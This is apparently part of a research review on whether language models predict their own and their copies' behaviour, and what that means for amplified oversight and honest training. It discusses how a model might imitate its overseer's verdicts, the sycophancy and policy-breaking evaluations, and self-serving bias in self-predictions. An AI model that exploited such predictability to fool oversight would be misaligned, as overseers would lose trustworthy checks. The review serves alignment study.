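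Small differences in depth may still matter a lot. In a test with written reasoning switched off, models had to give the final value of a variable after a series of updates such as "d = d + 3". GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell to half at a series about seven times as long as GPT-4's, and about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model's. This is compatible with Pachocki's figure, because a network that combines steps in pairs can square the length of the series it handles if its depth doubles. Better training could also explain the improvement, since a deeper network gains nothing until it learns to use the extra layers.

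### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

A predictor that directly imitates a copy that reasons in writing has to reach the copy's answer without writing out the reasoning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested how often the answer can be predicted before the reasoning begins. They had models reason before classifying a text, and trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict the final answer from the activations on the input alone. When a probe was confident, the system returned its prediction and the model wrote nothing. Across 27 datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the models by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4% on any dataset.

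A model's answer is harder to predict early when the question is harder. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes using probes to predict the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, while they were still reasoning. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, stopping a model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of its tokens with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that often require several steps, it saved 30%. The models had often settled on an answer to a recall question long before they finished writing, but many of the science questions needed the written steps.

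A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't yet done the reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny model with repeated layers on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every depth separated the cases perfectly, but so did probes on the input before any layers. A single bit recording whether there was a leak did almost as well, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such probes are therefore weak evidence about how the model thinks. This matters less for an imitator, because a verdict that is plain from the input takes little computation to predict, whether or not the copy reasoned about it.

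Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning measures more directly what the reasoning contributes. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected results from more than 100 papers that made this comparison. Written reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, the average was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. They also ran their own tests on MMLU, where nearly all the benefit came from cases in which the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign. Those models were much weaker than today's, and most had no special training in reasoning, so the size of the gains is out of date. The contrast between calculation and other judgments fits the later results from probes.

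Models have become better at calculating without writing out the steps. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, and he estimated that this length of time had been doubling every nine months. He also found that repeating a problem several times in the prompt raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from about 45% to 51%. Repetition lets the network do more computation in parallel but adds no layers, so some of the model's failures came from too little parallel computation rather than too few layers.

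### Which verdicts resist compression

For the engineer's tree, the number of copies matters less than what they pass to one another. One forward pass may be enough to predict the tree's answer if the copies pass up numbers to add, votes to count or facts that the imitator has also memorized. It may also be enough if the design is plainly sound or plainly unsafe, whether the tree has four copies or 121.

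Verdicts are harder to compress when each question depends on a detailed answer to the one before, as in the investigation of the riverbed, or when the verdict depends on one sequence of failures that looks like many others until somebody works it through. An imitator can still guess from surface features, but evidence from mathematics and logic problems suggests that its guesses will often be wrong. No theorem guarantees this for any realistic question, however, and models can answer increasingly long questions without writing out their reasoning.

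How much the difficulty matters in training depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose the imitator can predict the verdict with certainty for 95% of designs and can do no better than a coin toss on the rest. It then matches the overseer 97.5% of the time, and its average logarithmic penalty is 0.05 bits per label. Developers who wanted to use the labels to detect a direct imitator would have to search for difficult designs, because a random sample of bridges would contain few.

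## How well do language models predict their own behaviour and that of other models?

No theorem establishes how well an actual language model can predict its copies, so researchers have studied this experimentally. Their experiments test whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider does and whether it predicts itself accurately, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Only accuracy matters for imitating the engineer with three copies. An instrumental model that correctly predicts the copies' reports will match her verdicts, even if every other model could have made the same predictions. A model that predicts the reports better than any outsider may still be wrong too often to imitate her. Most of the published debate is about whether models predict themselves better than outsiders do, but the same experiments also measure accuracy.

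### Two models trained on the same records

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most later work builds on. To test whether Llama 70B, for example, has information about itself that other models lack, researchers record how it responds to many prompts and train it to answer questions about those responses. They then train a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Finally, both models predict what Llama will do on kinds of task that were not in the training data.

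If the records were the only source of information, Llama should have no consistent advantage. If it does have one, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

The questions are about a property of the response. For example, if Llama would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and the question is what the second character of its continuation would be, the correct answer is "u". Other questions are about whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

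Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. After 30,000 training examples, its accuracy on new datasets rose to 49.4%, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. Llama reached 48.5% on its own behaviour, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one of them being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

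The trained models also predicted probabilities. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer will be "a". Training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, even though the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question. Cross-prediction training, in which one model learns to predict another, reduced the error only to 21.3.

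In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So its predictions had partly followed the change, but they were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

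Models may predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves. Within one forward pass, the early layers would compute what the model would say, and later layers would extract the property being asked about. This would explain why GPT-4o could not reliably predict the third word of its response, and why models did badly when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, which requires composing much of the story. The preprint *Looking Inward* (2024) also reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. The training also did not consistently help models coordinate with their own copies.

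### Similarity or privileged access

Llama may predict Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is so different from Llama. A fairer comparison would use a model very similar to Llama, trained on the same data in the same way.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a model that differs only in seed.

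Within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Models that assigned similar probabilities tended to match each other's stated preferences, but once Song and colleagues controlled for this similarity, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. They found the same when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree.

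This experiment shows that when a model predicts its own behaviour better than a very different model does, that is weak evidence of privileged access. It doesn't refute the earlier experiment, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, and asking a model about good English is not quite the same as asking about its own probabilities.

The objection matters less when a model predicts its own copies, because it gets the full benefit of similarity whether or not that counts as introspection.

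Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could introspect on their sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of their output. Models wrote a "factual" or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models that read the same sentences.

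The amount of computation needed to predict a copy is also central to Christiano's later argument for copies, and an internal shortcut to the copy's answer would undermine that argument. The temperature test found no such shortcut, but temperature is a setting in the software that picks the tokens, and the network has no obvious way to detect it within a forward pass. A copy's answer about a bridge, by contrast, depends on the weights, which the predictor shares.

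### Predicting behaviour across many situations

The engineer may care less about one response than about a tendency, such as how often a copy abandons a correct judgment when she objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested predictions of such tendencies on nine evaluations covering sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour. It used six smaller models and three frontier models, the latter both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

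The sycophancy evaluation measured how often each model gave up a correct answer under pushback, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicted these rates. A correlation of 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives averages over all the evaluations and models.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
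|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model's answer, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
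| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The figure of 0.35 is partly due to averaging, which cancels some of the errors in individual answers. In a more direct comparison, models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

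The best predictor of a model's behaviour was how other models had behaved, which didn't require asking any model for a prediction. It gave a correlation of 0.53, because models have a lot in common. For instance, they find the same academic subjects hard, and on that evaluation the correlation was 0.83. But on one evaluation of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, it was −0.09. Self-knowledge would have been most useful there, because models differ most on this kind of behaviour, but the models' predictions about themselves reached only 0.11. The test was demanding, since the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

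Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves contained some extra information. After accounting for other models' behaviour, the correlation between what models predicted from the exact questions and what they did was still 0.12. Models given only a description of the situation also showed a clear bias, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

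More capable models weren't clearly better at predicting behaviour. On four text-based evaluations, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.36 when they saw the exact questions, compared with 0.32 for smaller models. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

### Training on one's own record

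Models can learn to predict their own tendencies, but the training can also change those tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily they agreed with statements, then measured their behaviour again. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B's predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.46. After training, they correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour, but at only 0.74 with the old behaviour described in the records. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Gemma-4-31B's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions correlated with both the old and the new at about 0.95.

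Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and the engineer's model has it too if her copies run the current weights. But the effect may often be small. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour. Regularly updating the training labels to match the changing model made no significant difference compared with using labels from the original model.

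Training models to predict properties of their individual responses did little to improve their reports of their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with 30,000 questions about properties of individual responses. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between Llama's reported tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.20.

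They offer an explanation as a hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the question. But no single forward pass contains a rate over hundreds of situations, so the model would have to work through the cases and count, or memorise the rate.

### Would a different prompt change the answer?

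An overseer's verdict can depend on small details of what the copies read, so an imitator also needs to predict the effect of changing those details. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using examples from real conversations. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a random-number function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

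They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no claims. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on almost 24,000 claims about Qwen and, in separate runs, on the same number about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did.

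All four trained models nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that only read the conversation and had no special training. Opus ranked a random true claim about Gemma above a random false one roughly 81% of the time. Tools that translate a model's activations into text or labelled features didn't improve Opus's predictions. If Gemma's activations held private information about the reasons for its behaviour, none of the tools extracted it in a useful form.

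Zeng and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. Models had to predict, for example, whether an edit would change their answer, how often their code would contain a certain feature, or how likely they were to answer correctly. The researchers compared each model's score with that of a simple rule that ignores the individual example. This comparison matters because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change.

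Even strong models made simple mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem wouldn't change their answer, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use one of a list of built-in functions, but it did so in only one of five samples.

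Zeng and colleagues trained three model families with reinforcement learning, which improved the overall scores of all three. But a model wasn't consistently the best predictor of itself. Qwen, the stronger model, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage over each other in predicting how likely an edit was to change their own answers.

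### Where an advantage does appear

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from models' explanations of their own judgments. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's judgment of a slightly different case, with and without reading its explanation.

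The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. If predictors are wrong 30% of the time without the explanation and 21% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points, so the score is 30%. The study's scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and scores fell in every model family. For GPT-5 models, the average fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

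The advantage is consistent but small, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 points. If predictors start with an error rate of 30%, even 4.3 points amount to only about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before its explanation and that outsiders never saw. Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, though it was still statistically significant.

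Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading one. In one example, GPT-5.2 decided that a car should continue straight ahead and hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own internal computations, such as which features they encode. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models explained themselves better than outside models did. Li and colleagues also found privileged access when a model predicted whether removing a planted hint from the prompt would change its answer. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues later found no privileged access in the same two models, and they aren't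 sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, since the original *Looking Inward* experiments found no advantage with hints either. Or private information may become useful only after a model has learned how the target usually behaves, which takes more data when the situations are varied.

Some models have an advantage in predicting themselves even without training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks in which they had to predict without written reasoning. One task was to predict a specified word among the first ten of an upcoming response. In another, a model wrote ten clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the comparison was with an average of other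 models, not with near twins, so similarity could explain the advantage.

Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 work through ethical dilemmas in writing, which gave the odds of each choice. In separate runs without written reasoning, the model either chose immediately or predicted what it would eventually choose. Its predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Judging a model by its immediate choices can therefore underestimate how well it can predict a copy that has time to reason.

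### When models disagree about facts

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations on a question whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to make the same prediction from another model's activations. On complete sets of questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. However, agreement between models can hide an advantage of using a model's own activations.

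The reason may be that the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. If the outsider's activations show that it can recall a fact, the target can probably recall it too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this set, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which grew in the deeper layers, as it would if the network were gradually retrieving a memory. The researchers found no advantage in mathematics.

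Choosing these questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because the information in its activations about its own memory is misleading here. The same disadvantage applied in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so the selection alone probably doesn't explain the gap on factual questions.

For the engineer, this means a model may be especially good at predicting whether a copy will recall the strength of an unusual grade of steel, but it has less of an advantage in predicting whether a copy will get a calculation right.

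### Why the results differ

The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. Self-prediction advantages appear most often when the model predicts its next few words, a fact it will recall or the reasons for a judgment it has just made, all of which a forward pass may already contain. The advantages mostly disappear for long responses, average tendencies and the varied effects of editing a prompt.

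Training has a less consistent effect. It produced large advantages in *Looking Inward* but none in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, and Naphade and colleagues found an advantage without it. Training seems to help a model use information that is already available, but in many tasks an outsider can learn just as much from the same records.

Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself also depends on which outside predictor it is compared with. Llama beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour, but the models that Song and colleagues tested had no advantage over very similar models. Blandfort and Pawar used an even stronger comparison, the measured behaviour of many other models. A model can have some private information about itself and still predict its own behaviour less accurately than this baseline, because the patterns that models share are more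 useful for prediction.

### What this means for imitating copies

A model can be good at predicting its own behaviour even if it doesn't outperform outsiders, since they may be good at it too. When Qwen and Llama learned to predict each other as well as themselves, they came close to the accuracy of a far stronger model. An imitator can also use the patterns that models share, whether or not those patterns count as self-knowledge.

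Many of these tests are also harder than an imitator's task. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their responses because predicting the response itself would have been too easy. A model could ignore the words "Suppose you were asked" and respond to the prompt. Similarly, if a copy's whole job is to say whether the steel is suitable, an instrumental model can predict the copy's answer by judging the steel.

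This shortcut works less well when the copy writes a long report, or when its answer depends on text that the imitator hasn't seen. The imitator then has to make the kinds of prediction that today's models are worst at. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained, and GPT-5.5 can't always predict that one added sentence will change its answer to a simple sum. But an imitator in training has thousands of the engineer's past verdicts to learn from, while most of the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had no practice.

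None of these experiments tests whether a person is harder for a model to predict when helped by its copies than when working alone, which is the comparison Christiano's 2021 proposal depends on. They compare how well different predictors predict the same model. A model that predicts its copies poorly could still predict an unaided engineer even worse.

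## Can a model learn to imitate a group of its own copies?

Christiano's iterated amplification trains a model to give the answers that a person would reach with help from copies of the model, so it fails if the model can't learn those answers. But in his 2021 proposal for honest training, he hopes that the same answers are hard to predict. Both could work if a model can learn the engineer's verdicts by studying bridges but not by predicting what she and the copies helping her will write.

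A model that matches a group's correct answers may have learned to imitate the group, or it may have learned to answer correctly. Matching the group's mistakes is better evidence that the model can imitate the group, unless it would have made the same mistakes alone.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues described the loop in 2018 for a model X and a human H. Human decisions are expensive, so the loop also trains a second model, H′, to do the human's part of the work: choosing smaller questions and combining the replies. Four processes run at the same time:

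1. The human answers some questions with help from copies of X, and the software records her smaller questions, the replies and her final answers.
2. H′ trains on these records.
3. H′ takes the human's place and, with copies of X, produces many more pairs of questions and answers.
4. X trains to give these answers directly, without the steps that led to them.

X answers at random at first, so its copies are useless and the human can answer only the questions that need no help. Once X has learned those answers, its copies can help with questions that are one step harder. X learns to answer these directly too, and the process repeats, with the amplified human always able to answer slightly harder questions than X can.

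### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule moves each of 64 objects to a new position, and X has to work out where a given object will be after up to 63 moves. A question about 40 moves, for example, can be split between two copies. One finds where the object will be after 20 moves, and the other starts from that position and finds where the object will be after 20 more. Fully splitting a question about 63 moves would produce a tree of 31 questions and 63 lookups, but X has to answer it directly. Other puzzles included finding the distance between two points in a network and calculating the value of a variable from a long list of definitions.

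A fixed program played the human and split the questions. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew each time X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. This agreement rate directly measures how well X imitates its overseer, not how often X is correct. X was always less accurate than the amplified system, but it learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers.

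The loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per puzzle from the program that split the questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But the loop used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and the copies had to produce the answers that X learned from.

These results show that a small network can learn the answers of a group that divides up a problem. But in the puzzle with 64 objects, a network can skip much of the tree of subproblems by combining the moves, as with the swaps of crates, and five rounds of doubling cover most of the work. X had six layers for reading the rule and three for answering the question, which left room for such a shortcut. Each puzzle also has one correct answer, which the amplified system nearly always gave by the end, so a network that had learned to solve the puzzle would look the same as one that had learned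 to predict its overseer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) called the idea very early-stage and said the only completed tests were in toy domains.

### Why the loop is not circular

Training produces successive versions of a model X, called X₁, X₂ and so on. It makes X₂ approximate the human helped by X₁, and then makes X₃ approximate the human helped by X₂. The overseer reaches each answer with an earlier version, even though X seems to be predicting a process that contains X. The answer therefore can't depend on the new version's prediction, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply.

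Even the contrary engineer causes no contradiction here. Suppose she always reverses her copy's answer, and X₁ outputs "safe" for a bridge. She labels the bridge unsafe, so X₂ learns to output "unsafe". With X₂ as her assistant, she labels it safe, X₃ learns to output "safe", and the labels keep alternating. Each version correctly predicts the labels it was trained on, but not the labels she gives when it assists her.

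In the puzzle with 64 objects, the answers stop changing because each one depends on answers to smaller questions. Once X correctly answers questions about 20 moves, the amplified answers about 40 moves are also correct and stay the same from one version to the next. Training can therefore settle the easiest questions first, then progressively harder ones. In practice the versions aren't cleanly separated, because X changes continuously and the copies run on averaged earlier weights. Early tests suggested that this averaging made training more stable without slowing it much.

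### A vote can be easier to predict than a voter

Other groups combine answers by voting, which evens out random differences between copies, as it did for the panel of 121. Suppose a copy says "yes" to a question with probability 0.7, and each copy draws its answer independently. A predictor that always guesses "yes" is right about one copy 70% of the time. It is right about the majority of three copies whenever at least two say "yes", which has probability

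0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With nine copies the figure is 90%.

Copies' answers can also vary together because of something missing from the predictor's input. Suppose the engineer words her question neutrally 80% of the time and in an alarmed tone 20% of the time, and sends the same wording to every copy. Each copy answers "yes" with probability 0.8 after the neutral wording and 0.3 after the alarmed one, so the average is again 0.7. A larger panel helps the predictor much less if its input doesn't include which wording she chose.

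| Copies in the panel | Best guess is right, independent answers | Average penalty in bits, independent answers | Best guess is right, hidden wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.88 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.75 | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.47 | 80% |

Adding more copies leaves the figure in the last column at about 80%, because the alarmed wording usually switches the whole panel's vote to "no". If the predictor sees the wording, it can predict a large panel's vote almost perfectly in both cases.

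Copies with the same visible prompt behave like independent samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After accounting for differences between problems, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. As such a group grows, its vote approaches the model's most common answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found in experiments that the two matched nearly 100% of the time as the number of samples grew.

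A vote can be predictable even when it is wrong. In Bay and Yearick's data, a single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% after about 64 attempts, although at least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a larger panel gives that wrong answer more reliably. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models this happens on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

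To imitate a panel, a model only needs to give the panel's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If the panel consists of its own copies, that is the answer the model would give most often.

### Errors that models share

Real overseers may use several prompts or several models, and a model's own answer then predicts the others' answers well only if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave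 the same wrong answer 97% of the time. An overseer whose copies run last month's weights may therefore make nearly the same mistakes as the current model.

A common way to express such overlap is the effective number of votes. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, and a simulation with independent judges predicted 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Written reasoning made the errors slightly more alike,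 raising the correlation to 0.46.

Changing the prompt seems to add less variety than changing the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of judges for product data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, and changing the prompt added little variety compared with changing the family. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a similar measure on a task with no single correct answer. Sixteen models were equivalent to 1.69 distinct voices on average, and repeated runs of a single model to 1.43.

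Would developers make the overseer harder to predict by replacing her copies with models from another company? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

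Using one method of reading judgments from models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% at 0.26. The actual rates of shared error in the study were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another method of reading the activations, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family. Using an overseer from a different supplier may therefore do little to make its mistakes differ from those of the model in training.

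*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### People are less alike than models

Data on separate groups of people and models give some indirect evidence about whether copies make the engineer harder to predict.

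Kohli's items each have labels from 100 people. If 70 of them chose "contradiction" for an item, a predictor that guesses "contradiction" will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time and the majority every time. A group of people can therefore be easier to predict than one person, just as a panel of copies can be easier to predict than one copy. But the predictor has to identify the most common label. On the main dataset, which included many items that people disagreed about, the nine models missed it on 28% to 36% of items.

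People's votes were also more independent than the models'. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human estimate uses labels drawn at random from the pool, so it doesn't account for the habits of individual people. In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

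This suggests that the copies may be the most predictable part of an amplified overseer. If the engineer adopts the majority view of three copies instead of using her own irregular judgment, the model can predict her verdict from its own answer. She then becomes easier to imitate than when she worked alone, which is the opposite of what Christiano's proposal needs. If she treats the reports as evidence and weighs them herself, the model has to predict both her judgment and the reports she will read. Neither Kohli's data nor the forecasting data include people who read models' reports before deciding, so they don't show which effect is larger.

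### Training a model on its own votes

A model can be trained to produce in one attempt the answer that most of its copies would give. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer as the label, with no correct answers supplied from outside. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving an answer a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

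Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score for single answers on four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%. In further tests, the trained model's single answers were more accurate on every benchmark than the original model's vote over 64 answers. The trained model could surpass the original model's vote because the training labels came from the current model's votes, so they improved as the model did.

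Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others that Zuo and colleagues tested. But its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7% when it trained on those questions. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark but only 17 on the hardest.

Training can work even when most of the votes are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and five attempts give 7, 7, 9, 10 and 15. The vote is 7, so both attempts that gave 7 wrongly get a reward. The other three are also wrong, but they don't match the vote, so they correctly get nothing. On one competition, the initial votes were right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right because the model's wrong answers varied widely.

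Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers reinforces mistakes when many of those answers agree on something wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and then gains a larger share of the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from taking too few samples from errors in the answer that most samples would give. Developers can reduce the effects of the first kind, but they generally can't identify the second without outside information.

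These experiments are strong evidence that a model can imitate a vote of its copies, including their mistakes. The task is unusually easy, because the model only has to give its own favourite answer more consistently. This also makes the vote a poor test of honesty, because a model that reports its own best answer will nearly always agree with one that predicts the vote.

The trained models still wrote out their reasoning before answering, so they had replaced 64 runs with one run, not with one forward pass.

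### When one step can change the verdict

Votes hide individual mistakes, but some groups magnify them. Suppose nine copies work in sequence. Each checks one detail of the bridge and either keeps the previous copy's verdict or reverses it. A predictor that judges each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the final verdict right only if it makes an even number of mistakes. The probability of this is

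(1 + 0.8⁹) / 2 ≈ 0.57,

which is little better than tossing a coin. If the nine copies voted instead, and seven of them favoured approval, the same predictor would get the majority right about 98% of the time.

Most groups that divide a problem or argue fall between these extremes. In the engineer's original arrangement, one report on weak steel can outweigh two favourable ones, but most reports won't reverse the verdict. Debate among copies is harder to place because "debate" can mean two arrangements, as *MADA-RL* (2026) points out. In the first, the copies show each other their answers and revise them. For example, the prompt in *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives each agent the others' latest answers as advice for revising its own. In the second, debaters defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner.

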